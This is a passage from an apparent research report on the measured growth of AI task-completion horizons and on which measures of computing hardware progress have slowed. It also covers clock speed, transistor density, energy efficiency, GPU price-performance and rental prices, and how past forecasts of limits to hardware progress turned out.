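METR's later measurements soon passed the fitted ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its public results seven weeks before the date of Ge and colleagues' paper, had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval of 1.8 to 20 hours made that result inconclusive on its own. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which followed about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the bottom of that range is well above 3.5 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January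 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March thought this much too conservative.

By May, METR's standard tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure. Ge and colleagues' two-technology forecast was due to fall below METR's original exponential from about July 2026. A seven-month doubling time, restarted from 92 minutes in April 2025, would have reached only about 7 hours by then. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 had already passed that level in February.

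The growth rate is much more certain than any single model's time horizon. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the individual horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could change too if METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

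The unit of measurement can also create or hide a bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task equally harder for AI. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A chart of time horizons exaggerates progress through the first range, but this isn't evidence of a plateau, because the recent growth was in the range where longer tasks are harder.

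METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its own data. METR had seen no sign of a slowdown, and with data only from the left side of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings, as in the numerical example above. The failure of one fitted ceiling shows only that the 2025 data were insufficient to locate a limit, and AI capabilities may still have one.

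### A forecast that remains open

Jin and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to GPU transistor counts from 1982 to 2022. The curve approaches saturation after 2035, so a clear test won't be possible until the early 2030s, when growth should be slowing noticeably if the curve is right.

The early evidence is only indirect. The transistor count of Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU rose from 80 billion in 2022 to 336 billion in 2026, doubling about every 1.9 years. But the forecast is for the average new GPU, including cheap ones, and the 2026 product, Rubin, combines two large chips in one package.

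The saturation date is likely to be unreliable, partly because Jin and colleagues minimised squared errors on a linear scale. Transistor counts grew by a factor of many thousands over the forty years of data, so the chips of the 1980s and 1990s could hardly affect the fit, which depends on a much shorter period.

The other reason is their treatment of uncertainty. They calculated 95 percent confidence bands for their forecasts of AI systems with a formula meant for a straight line. The formula allows for scatter around the fitted curve but not for the many other ceilings that would fit almost as well. An accurate band for an early logistic curve would be very lopsided, because the data can rule out ceilings close to the current level but not ones far above it.

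### What a fit can contribute

Fitted curves are useful for detecting a slowdown that has already begun. Burg and Ausubel found that the doubling time had lengthened from 17 to 33 months, and that finding about the past holds whatever happens next. A fit can also rule out low ceilings. If a quantity has grown at a steady percentage rate up to the present, with errors of only a few percent, it can't be at half of a logistic ceiling, because its growth rate would already have halved.

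To estimate how much growth remains, a forecaster needs information beyond the growth curve itself. In 1975, the total number of components per chip was still growing exponentially, but Moore could see that chips had little wasted space left, so cleverer design could add few more components.

Such estimates can also be wrong, as they have been for oil, because a new technique may enlarge the stock. But engineers can already check and narrow an estimate such as Ho and colleagues' ceiling for chip efficiency, whereas someone who relies on a fitted curve has to wait until most of the growth is over.

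## Which measures of hardware progress have slowed, and which have not?

Several measures of hardware progress slowed years ago, so we can see what happened to them without estimating a ceiling. Growth in clock speed slowed most sharply, while computing speed per dollar kept growing at close to its historical rate, at least until the end of 2025.

### Clock speed

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740 kilohertz. *45-year CPU evolution* (2018) puts the growth in clock speed from that chip to the 3-gigahertz (GHz) chips of 2008 at 25 percent a year. But Intel was already selling a 3 GHz chip in 2002, so clock speed rose faster than that average and then stopped rising. It rose 200-fold between 1986 and 2003, or 37 percent a year, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022).

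Clock speeds have grown very slowly since 2004. Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 3.8 GHz late that year, and its 2024 equivalent can reach 6.2 GHz for short periods. That is growth of 2.6 percent a year, or one doubling every 27 years.

Much of the earlier rise in clock speed came from dividing each instruction into more and shorter steps, as on an assembly line, which designers couldn't keep doing forever. *CPU DB*, an article introducing a Stanford database of 790 processors, estimates that faster transistors alone would have brought clocks to only about 500 megahertz (MHz). Intel's 386 of 1985 used two steps, and one version of the Pentium 4 used more than 30. Chips with so many steps used energy inefficiently, and designers later went back to fewer.

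### Why Dennard scaling failed

The cause of the stop was heat. The power that a chip uses per unit of area is roughly proportional to

capacitance per area × V² × f

where V is the voltage and f the clock speed. If every length shrinks by a factor k, each transistor's capacitance falls by k, but k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, so capacitance per area rises by k. Dennard scaling calls for cutting the voltage by k and raising the clock speed by k. Power per area then changes by k × (1/k²) × k = 1, which means that it stays constant.

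The industry had departed from this rule long before the mid-2000s. Between the 386 and the Pentium 4, lengths shrank 16-fold, but voltage fell only fourfold and clock speed rose 200-fold. By the formula, power per area should have risen by a factor of 16 × (1/4²) × 200 = 200. The slow fall in voltage accounts for a factor of 16, and the fast rise in clock speed accounts for the remaining 12.5. The actual increase, according to *CPU DB*, was about 32-fold, because engineers found ways to save power, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip.

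*Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) describes the same departure from the rule, with voltage falling by about 15 percent per generation instead of 30. By the early 1990s, processors produced more heat per area than the coil of a hot plate. Manufacturers could tolerate the heat until cooling became too expensive.

Lower voltages would have solved the problem, but they make transistors leak. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, but some current still flows below it. At room temperature, this current falls at most tenfold for each 60 millivolts, so lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts can increase the leakage a hundredfold. Lowering only the supply voltage makes the transistor slow. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) identifies leakage and the threshold as the two things Dennard's 1974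 rule overlooked, and dates the rule's breakdown to about 2006. Intel had already cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004.

Other sources date the failure from 2000 to later than 2019. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) argued that it was too early to conclude that the rule had failed, because power per area had stayed roughly constant in most generations of chips. But designers can also keep power per area constant by limiting the clock speed to what the cooling allows, so this is weak evidence that the rule still held.

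A processor can also get faster by doing more in each clock cycle. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 test results from 2017 to 2024, and they still rise, so Katti and colleagues go too far in describing the speed of a single sequence of instructions as essentially flat since 2010. But the fitted line is straight, which means scores grow by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. Some of the gain is due to software. Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, attributes most of it to compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for the chip. *CPU DB* found that scores on one test program rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware.

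### Transistors per chip and density

The number of transistors per chip shows no such break. *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (Jani, 2021) traces the rise from 2,300 on the 4004 to 54 billion on Nvidia's A100 in 2020, a doubling every two years. Nvidia's Rubin continued the trend in 2026 with 336 billion.

But a chip can now be several pieces of silicon, called dies, joined in one package. Manufacturers do this because lithography machines can print a pattern of at most about 860 square millimetres at once, and the largest AI chips reached nearly that size years ago. The AMD processor with 19 billion transistors that Rupp used in 2018 to show that the trend was continuing already had four dies. Rubin has two large dies, so each holds at most 168 billion transistors. Since the single-die H100 of 2022, the transistor count per die has doubled only about every 3.7 years, half as fast as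 the count per package.

Density is therefore a better measure of progress in manufacturing. According to *CPU DB*, the number of transistors on a processor grew 16,000-fold in the 25 years after the 386 while the area of the chip almost tripled, so density must have grown about 5,600-fold, doubling every two years. More recently, the density of Apple's leading phone processor rose from about 134 million transistors per square millimetre in 2020 to about 183 million in 2023, a doubling time of 6.7 years. Burg and Ausubel's longer series for Intel's densest chips shows an earlier slowdown, in which the doubling time rose from 17 to 33 months.

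The next gains in density look smaller. TSMC expects an increase of close to 20 percent from its 2 nm node to the following one. If generations are three years apart and each adds 20 percent, density will double only every 11 years.

### Memory and disks

Processors keep the data they use most often in SRAM, a fast memory on the chip. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell shrank from about 0.074 square micrometres at the 16 nm node to 0.021 at 5 nm in 2020. It didn't shrink in the main version of the 3 nm node. A chip with a lot of SRAM therefore gains much less from a new node than one that is mostly logic.

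Katti and colleagues expect severe difficulties below about 10 nm for SRAM, for the DRAM used as main memory, and for flash storage. DRAM and flash store data as electric charge, and a smaller cell holds less of it. Flash manufacturers avoided the problem by stacking cells in layers. They began selling 24-layer chips in 2013 and passed 300 layers about a decade later. Total capacity kept rising although the cells had stopped shrinking.

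Kryder's law, the disk-drive counterpart of Moore's law, holds that the amount of data per unit of disk surface grows exponentially. The largest desktop drives went from about 17 gigabytes in 1997 to 1,000 in 2007, doubling every 1.7 years. By early 2025 the largest drive held 36,000 gigabytes, a doubling every 3.5 years since 2007, and part of that increase came from adding more disks to each drive.

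The fall in storage prices slowed more. A gigabyte cost roughly $10 in 2000 and 10 cents in 2010, but bulk buyers still paid about 1.4 cents in 2022. The price halved every 18 months until 2010, then took more than four years to halve.

The physical cause is similar to the one that limits transistors. A bit on a disk occupies a patch of magnetic grains, and heat can flip a grain that is too small. Grains of a more stable material resist this, but writing to them takes a stronger magnetic field than the drive's head can produce. Seagate's newest drives briefly heat each spot with a laser to make writing easier. This has allowed some further growth, but not at the old rate.

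### Energy efficiency

In 2011 Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues found that the number of calculations per unit of energy had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. By 2000, efficiency had improved more than ten-billion-fold, according to Electronic Design's *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (2016).

Koomey explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that a slowdown in the original study's data went unnoticed because the study didn't examine the years after 2000 separately. In those years, efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, and new data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on this slower trend. Over 16 years, efficiency would improve 1,000-fold at the old rate but 71-fold at the new one. A fit to sixty years of data could hide the slowdown because most of the growth had come earlier.

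Koomey also argued that efficiency at full speed matters little for a laptop, which is idle most of the time. Efficiency in typical use improved faster from 2008 to 2016 because manufacturers reduced standby power. But AI data centres keep their chips busy, so the slower, full-speed figure is the relevant one for them.

Other hardware gives similar results. The best system on the Green500 list, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, improved from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, doubling every 2.6 years. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. The group's November 2026 overview, *What you need to know about AI chips*, repeats the 40 percent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29 percent a year. The overview's example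 supports the slower rate. The B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which implies a doubling time of 2.5 years.

### The largest supercomputers

Twice a year, the TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest known supercomputers by their speed at solving a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. Their combined speed doubled about every 14 months from 1993 to 2013. *Green HPC* (2024) finds a clear break in this trend in the second half of 2013. Growth then slowed to a doubling about every two years. The total was 274 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) in June 2014 and 18,740 in June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

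Performance growth has slowed more among smaller systems. The performance of the 500th machine on the list grew 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55 percent a year from 2008 to 2014, according to a news report reposted by Cybercure Blog (2014). From June 2014 to June 2026, it grew 28 percent a year.

Analysts disagree about whether supercomputers now lag behind Moore's law, mainly because they use different versions of it. In 2019 The Next Platform wrote that supercomputers' combined speed, then 1,560 petaflops, should have been about 4,000. The total was 223 petaflops in June 2013. Doubling every 18 months would have raised it to about 3,600 by 2019, and doubling every two years, Moore's own rate, would have raised it to about 1,800. Supercomputers were only slightly behind the two-year rate.

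Buyers caused part of the slowdown. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, points out that the average system's time on the list had tripled since 2008, and that a centre already using all its available power can't simply add more machines. Replacement has since slowed further, and the November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, by far the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026).

The list also leaves out many of the largest machines, since companies and Chinese laboratories often don't submit results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers, which use lower-precision numbers, grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of each AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so roughly another 1.6-fold must have come from using more chips. Whether growth in the largest computers slowed in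 these years therefore depends on which computers are counted.

### Computing speed per dollar

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus, gives the longest record of price-performance. It found that performance had improved between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold over arithmetic done by hand, depending on the standard used. Growth became much faster around the Second World War. A 2001 version of the paper gave a doubling time of 1.6 years for speed per dollar.

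Epoch AI examined 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew 33 percent a year. For the GPUs that researchers used for AI, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI's later series shows growth of 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025.

The two results differ mainly because they measure different things. The earlier study counted every GPU model once, including gaming cards that few AI companies buy, and used the speed of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The later series weights each chip by the money spent on it. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the bits in each operation, using whichever number format gives the highest result. Doubling the speed by halving the precision therefore doesn't count as progress, but adding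 faster circuits for AI arithmetic does.

Comparing two Nvidia chips shows how much this matters. The P100 cost $5,700 at launch in 2016, and the H100 cost $34,000 at launch in 2022. The table uses these prices and Nvidia's figures for peak speed.

| Arithmetic compared | Speed of the H100 relative to the P100 | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, on ordinary circuits | 6.3 times | 1.1 times |
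| 16-bit, with the H100's special matrix circuits | 47 times | 7.8 times |
| 8-bit on the H100, 16-bit on the P100 | 93 times | 16 times |

Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over those six years, so the gains in constant dollars are somewhat larger. Even so, price-performance barely improved by the first measure and doubled about every 18 months by the last. Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses 32-bit speeds and warns that modern AI training usually runs faster.

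The later series covers only three years and about one change of generation. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent for annual growth, and comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40 percent. Part of the gain comes from the GB300, which Nvidia made about 50 percent faster than the GB200 with 4-bit numbers but no faster with 8-bit ones. If we count the GB300 at its 8-bit speed, growth between the first and last quarters falls to about 31 percent a year, close to the result for 2006 to 2021. Growth has therefore accelerated for companies that can use 4-bit arithmetic, but it is doubtful whether it has for others.

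Prices also include the seller's profit. In this series, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as the H100, but the TPU's price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's margin.

### Prices in 2026

The series ends in 2025, and prices rose in 2026 instead of falling. An H100 on a one-year contract rented for $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so a dollar of rent bought 28 percent less computing on the same chip. Rent for the newer B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to an index cited by Tunguz.

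GPU rental prices stayed high into the autumn of 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median advertised price of the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and older chips became cheaper. These medians are less reliable than the price of a single chip because the products and sellers changed over time. But IntuitionLabs also found that Amazon's price for reserved H100s rose 15 percent between August and October 2026.

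Purchase prices are harder to find. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists the H100 at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, which is little or no cheaper than at its launch four years earlier. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in making purchases look expensive, but its range is consistent with the $26,000 that Epoch AI assumes for 2025.

These increases can happen without chip technology getting worse, because rent depends on demand and on the price of parts such as memory, which also became more expensive in 2026. A forecast of how much computing AI companies can afford therefore can't rely on chip specifications alone.

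### Which curve fits

*Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020), a paper on climate modelling, describes the record of processor speed as a "sigmoid taper". The record looks like an S-curve on a chart, but its timing doesn't fit a logistic curve. A quantity that grows logistically with growth rate a takes 2 ln 9 / a years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. With the growth rate of 1986 to 2003 (a = 0.31) and a ceiling of 4 GHz, clock speed should have taken 14 years to rise from 0.4 to 3.6 GHz. Intel's processors did so in six, between 1998 and 2004. A steeper logistic curve can match those six years, but it puts clock speed in 1986 below 0.1 MHz, when the 386 ran at 16 MHz.

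Two exponentials with a break between them fit much better. Growth sped up to 56 percent a year between 1998 and 2002, shortly before it stopped, so there was no gradual slowdown to serve as a warning.

Suppose price-performance followed a logistic curve, with a doubling time that began at Nordhaus's 1.6 years and had lengthened to 2.46 years by 2013, the midpoint of the period covered by Epoch AI's first study. Price-performance would then have been at 35 percent of its ceiling in 2013 and would have grown by less than 1 percent in 2024.

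| Curve | Clock speed | Price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | Predicts about 4,000 GHz in 2026 | Fits the period since 1940 roughly, with a doubling time of about 2.3 years |
| Logistic | Too gradual around 2000, or far too low in the 1980s | Predicts almost no growth by 2024 if the slowdown after 2006 was the bend |
| Broken exponential | Fits well, with a break in about 2003 | Fits the break around the Second World War; a later slowdown is uncertain |

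The research group AI Impacts estimated the 2.3-year figure, which Epoch AI cites. Because the price-performance series combine different machines and measures, they can't show whether growth really slowed after 2000. They also can't rule out a logistic curve with a ceiling far above today's level.

### What kept price-performance rising

Parallelism was the first substitute for faster clocks. Because power is proportional to voltage squared times frequency (V²f), two slow processors can use less power than one fast one. If each runs at half the speed and 80 percent of the voltage, the pair does the same work with 64 percent of the power (2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64). Markov notes that this works only if dividing the task adds little extra work.

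Chipmakers can keep adding processors, but this improves price-performance only while each processor gets cheaper. Two dies in a package cost about twice as much as one. The cost per transistor has stopped falling at the leading edge, so adding processors now mostly raises speed and cost together.

Specialised circuits gave the largest single gain. An ordinary processor must fetch and decode an instruction for each operation, which can take far more energy than the arithmetic. The matrix circuits in AI chips, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, perform many multiplications per instruction. If an instruction uses 20 units of energy and each multiplication uses one, a single multiplication takes 21 units in total. With 128 multiplications per instruction, each takes only 1.16 units, an 18-fold saving. Doubling the multiplications per instruction to 256 saves only another 7 percent. Designers can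 repeat the large gain for other kinds of calculation, but there is little left to gain this way for the matrix multiplication that dominates AI today.

Gains from lower precision have the clearest limit, because AI chips already use 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains were gone by 2025, with little or no room to use fewer bits.

Epoch AI's introduction to its hardware database puts growth in the raw number of operations per second at around 20 percent a year, before the gains from tensor cores and lower precision. With those gains, growth per chip is about 60 percent a year. If tensor cores and lower precision stopped contributing and nothing replaced them, a chip's speed would take roughly 3.8 years to double instead of 1.5.

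Better memory and faster communication between chips can also increase the useful work a chip does. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, by a measure that includes both, grew nearly twice as much in a year as its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic. Improvements in memory and communication could therefore replace lower precision as a source of gains for a time, although they also have limits.

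### The record by measure

The dates are approximate, and "none" means no clear slowdown in the data described above.

| Measure | Trend | Date of slowdown | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 37% a year from 1986 to 2003, then about 3% | 2003–2005 | Parallel processors |
| Transistors per package | Doubling every 2 years since 1971 | None | Several dies in one package since the late 2010s |
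| Transistor density | Doubling every 2 years, recently every 6.7 | About 2020 | Larger packages and stacking |
| SRAM cell size | Shrank 3.5-fold from 16 nm to 5 nm, then stopped | About 2020 | Stacked memory |
| Disk capacity | Doubling every 1.7 years to 2007, then every 3.5 | About 2010 | More disks per drive, laser heating and flash |
| Energy efficiency at full speed | Doubling every 1.6 years, then every 2.6 | About 2000 | Specialised circuits and lower precision |
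| Combined speed of the TOP500 | Doubling every 14 months, then every 2 years | 2013 | AI supercomputers outside the list |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | Doubling every 9 months from 2019 to 2025 | None | – |
| GPU price-performance, 32-bit | Doubling every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021; almost flat between the P100 and H100 | After 2016 for Nvidia's leading AI chips | Matrix circuits and lower precision |
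| AI chip price-performance, weighted by spending | Doubling every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025 | None by the end of 2025; rents rose in 2026 | – |

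## How past predictions of the end of hardware progress turned out

Engineers predicted some of these slowdowns years ahead, but they also predicted many that never came. Most of their predictions included a specific cause, such as heat or the wavelength of light, so we can check the reasoning as well as the date.

### The smallest workable transistor

A transistor's channel is the strip of silicon that carries current when the transistor is on. In 1972 the shortest channels were about 4 micrometres (µm) long. Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, calculated that channels in a circuit running at 2 volts could be no shorter than about 0.4 µm.

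A transistor's channel lies between two contacts, each surrounded by a zone without free charges. If the zones meet, current flows even when the transistor should be off. Adding impurities to the silicon narrows the zones, but turning the transistor on then requires a stronger electric field. Too strong a field destroys the insulating layer beneath the gate. Hoeneisen and Mead allowed about half the field at which insulators failed, a choice they called arbitrary. They also ruled out insulators thinner than 5 nm, because electrons would tunnel through them.

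Hoeneisen and Mead put the maximum density at about 30 million transistors per square centimetre, and thought chips would reach it within a decade at the growth rate of the time. Intel's chips passed that density around 1999, and by 2020 the best smartphone processors were more than 300 times as dense. Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) summarises the industry's roadmap for 2001, which lists processor gates 65 nm long at 1.2 volts, with an insulator 2.2 nm thick. Hoeneisen and Mead had calculated a minimum gate length of 250 nm at 1 volt, and expected to be right within a factor of two.

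Designers had accepted some leakage through thinner insulators. In 2007, when the leakage had become too great, Intel replaced the silicon dioxide with a hafnium compound. Hoeneisen and Mead had stated that their limits applied only to flat transistors made of silicon and silicon dioxide. Their minimum gate length for such transistors, about 20 nm, proved much more accurate. Intel's gates were still 26 nm long in 2011, when it gave up flat transistors.

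The paper was optimistic for its time because it predicted transistors a tenth as long as existing ones. Mead recalled in a 2005 conversation with Moore that not everyone had believed transistors could keep shrinking (transcribed in Microprocessor Report, 2005).

### The repeated end of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuit patterns with light, and from 1977 onwards experts repeatedly predicted that electron beams or X-rays would soon have to replace light. Henderson (1994) interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry for *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* to find out why these predictions kept being wrong.

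The smallest feature that a printing machine can resolve is

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The constant k₁ depends on the lens, the light-sensitive coating and how well the manufacturer controls the process. In the late 1970s, experts assumed k₁ was 1 and NA was at most 0.167. They thought the wavelength could fall from 436 nm to about 240 nm, which gave a limit of 0.24 / 0.167 = 1.44 µm.

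The need to keep the image in focus limited NA. The image is sharp only within a certain distance of the wafer's surface, called the depth of focus, which equals 0.5 × wavelength / NA². Dividing this by the resolution, with k₁ = 1, gives 0.5 / NA. Manufacturers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, so NA could be no more than 0.5 / 3 = 0.167. This was also about the highest NA that the mirrors in the leading machines of the day could achieve.

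All these numbers changed. Machines with glass lenses replaced those with mirrors, and Nikon and Canon made much larger lenses than experts had thought possible. Manufacturers learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the resolution, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Better coatings and process control reduced k₁. By 1994 these changes had lowered the supposed limit to 0.2 µm, and experts again expected a replacement for optical lithography within three or four years.

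| Forecast | Supposed limit of optical printing |
|---|---|
| Industry experts, late 1970s | 1.44 µm |
| Assumption behind X-ray programmes, according to the website SemiWiki | 0.25 µm |
| Industry experts in 1994, according to Henderson | 0.20 µm |
| Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* | 0.18 µm |
| A 1990s roadmap, according to the trade-magazine writer Griff Resor | 0.13 µm |

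Optical machines eventually printed lines about 0.04 µm wide in a single exposure, 36 times finer than the limit from the 1970s, and even finer lines with several exposures. The single-exposure figure used 193 nm light, a numerical aperture (NA) of 1.35 (with water between the lens and the wafer) and a k₁ of about 0.28. The larger NA accounts for a factor of 8.1, the lower k₁ for 3.6, and the drop in wavelength from 240 to 193 nm for only 1.24. Nearly all of the unexpected progress came from NA and k₁, although experts had thought only wavelength could still improve.

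Extreme ultraviolet light took over the finest patterns in about 2019, four decades after the first forecasts. Until then, competing technologies had to match an established one that kept improving. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 µm, but by 1994 they had to reach 0.1 µm to be worth buying. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray technology. The engineer Fabian Pease concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it.

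### Moore's end dates

Gordon Moore was often wrong about particular limits, as he acknowledged. In *Keynote Transcript* (Moore, 1997), a speech to Intel's developers, he recalled concluding early on that insulating layers could never be thinner than about 100 nm. He had assumed that atoms landed at random, which would leave holes in a thinner film. But chemical forces build the film layer by layer, and by 1997 it was 3 nm thick. Moore had also "proved" that silicon wafers wider than three quarters of an inch would yield no working chips, but by 1997 the standard width was eight inches.

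Moore's calculation in 1975 correctly implied that growth would slow immediately, but he forecast the slowdown for five years later because Intel was about to launch some very dense memory chips. Stray radiation from the packaging caused errors in those chips, so Intel never sold them as memories, and growth slowed at once.

Moore's dates for the end of miniaturisation are surprisingly consistent.

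| Statement | Expected end |
|---|---|
| 1997 speech, citing an Intel colleague's extrapolation | 2017 |
| 2005, in *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore* | 2015–2025 |
| 2007, in TechCentral.ie's *Moore gives his law 10-15 years* (2007) | 2017–2022 |

Transistor density stopped doubling every two years around 2020, within both of the later ranges. Moore had expected a fundamental barrier, but manufacturers have continued to shrink transistors at a slower pace.

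In 1997, Moore described the silicon dioxide insulator, by then only several molecules thick, as the obstacle. He expected about five more generations before such limits mattered, which meant the 45 nm chips of 2007. Fox News' *Moore's Law Won't Last Forever, Says Moore* reports that he named the same insulator as a practical limit in 2007. He was right about silicon dioxide, but the industry had a replacement ready, and Intel switched to hafnium in the 45 nm generation.

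Moore's economic forecast has also held. Chip sales had grown by about 20 percent a year for three decades, and in 1995 the industry was on course to reach 1 percent of world output by about 2005 and 10 percent by 2025. Moore said that growth would have to slow and that he would be surprised if the industry's share went much above 1 percent. From 1995 to 2024 sales grew by about 5 percent a year, to roughly 0.6 percent of world output. His forecast for factory costs was too pessimistic. He expected work on a $3 billion plant to start by 1998, but in 2005 he still gave $3 billion as the current price.

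### Warnings about heat

The warnings about heat were much more accurate. In the 1997 speech, Moore compared a 10-watt processor with one two generations later. The new chip would run five times as fast, with twice the area and four times the capacitance per unit of area. At the same voltage it would use 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 times the power, or 400 watts.

Moore's capacitance figure was probably too high. Under Dennard's rule, halving every length only doubles the capacitance per unit of area, which gives a power estimate of 200 watts. Cutting the voltage from 3.3 to 1.7 volts lowers the estimate to 53 watts. Intel's first Pentium 4, made with that later technology in 2000, ran at about 1.7 volts and used about 55 watts. The close match is partly luck, because the chip was faster than Moore had assumed, but the method worked.

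Corcoran (2001) reported that the most powerful processors could use more than 1,000 watts by 2004 if designs didn't change, and that many of the problems could arrive within about four years. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's technology chief, warned that unless designs changed, chips would be as hot as a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and as hot as the Sun's surface by 2015 (The Register, *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*, 2001).

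No desktop processor reached 1,000 watts. Intel's hottest desktop processor in 2004 used about 115 watts, because the company stopped raising clock speeds and cancelled the designs that depended on higher ones. The warning was conditional, and the industry avoided the outcome by making the recommended change, so the warning should count as correct, including its date.

### Disk density

Disk engineers gave a similar warning twice. In 1997 Stanley Charap and colleagues calculated that heat would begin to erase data at about 36 gigabits per square inch. Manufacturers passed that density within about five years and reached more than 100 gigabits by improving the magnetic layers. They then turned the magnetised regions upright, which left room for more of them. In 2000 Roger Wood of IBM estimated that upright recording could reach about 1,000 gigabits per square inch. Drives reached roughly that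 level in the mid-2010s. They then improved slowly for years because the next solution, heating the disk with a laser, wasn't ready for mass production until about 2024.

### Clock speeds that never arrived

Many of the people who understood the heat problem still expected much faster clocks. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) warned that power would become a limiting factor and proposed putting several processors on one chip. In the same paper, he predicted that a 2010 processor would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform more than a trillion operations per second. Intel expected 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade, according to Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors*.

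The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors made the same mistake. More than 800 specialists contributed to its 2001 edition. The table compares forecasts with the fastest desktop processors Intel sold.

| Forecast | Year it was for | Predicted clock speed | Actual clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | More than 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | Just under 4 GHz |
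| Roadmap, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | Just under 4 GHz |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 4.2 GHz |

Intel's forecast for 2000 was about six times too low, and Gelsinger's forecast for 2010 was five to eight times too high, although he was right about the billion transistors. The earlier error may have contributed to the later one, since the 2001 paper describes how badly Intel had underestimated progress in 1989.

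The roadmap's contributors expected clock speeds to grow more slowly, because about half of the past growth had come from doing less work in each clock cycle, and that method had nearly reached its limit. They also calculated that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016. But they left the projected clock speeds in the table, partly because the roadmap set requirements for suppliers as well as making predictions. Kahng lists this dual role as a source of tension, along with the term "red brick" for a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet. The roadmap did not include a firm limit on power until 2007, after clock speeds had stalled. That edition cut the expected growth in clock speed to about 8 percent a year, and later editions cut it to 4 percent.

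The roadmap's predictions of feature size in memory chips were far more accurate. The 2001 edition forecast that half the spacing between lines would be 22 nm in 2016, and Samsung began mass production at 18 nm that year. Forecasts in earlier editions had been too cautious. The 1999 edition forecast 100 nm for 2005, but Semiconductor Digest reports that the 2001 edition brought this forward to 2003. The 2001 forecast for processor gates was too optimistic. It gave a length of 9 nm for 2016, when Intel's gates were about 20 nm long.

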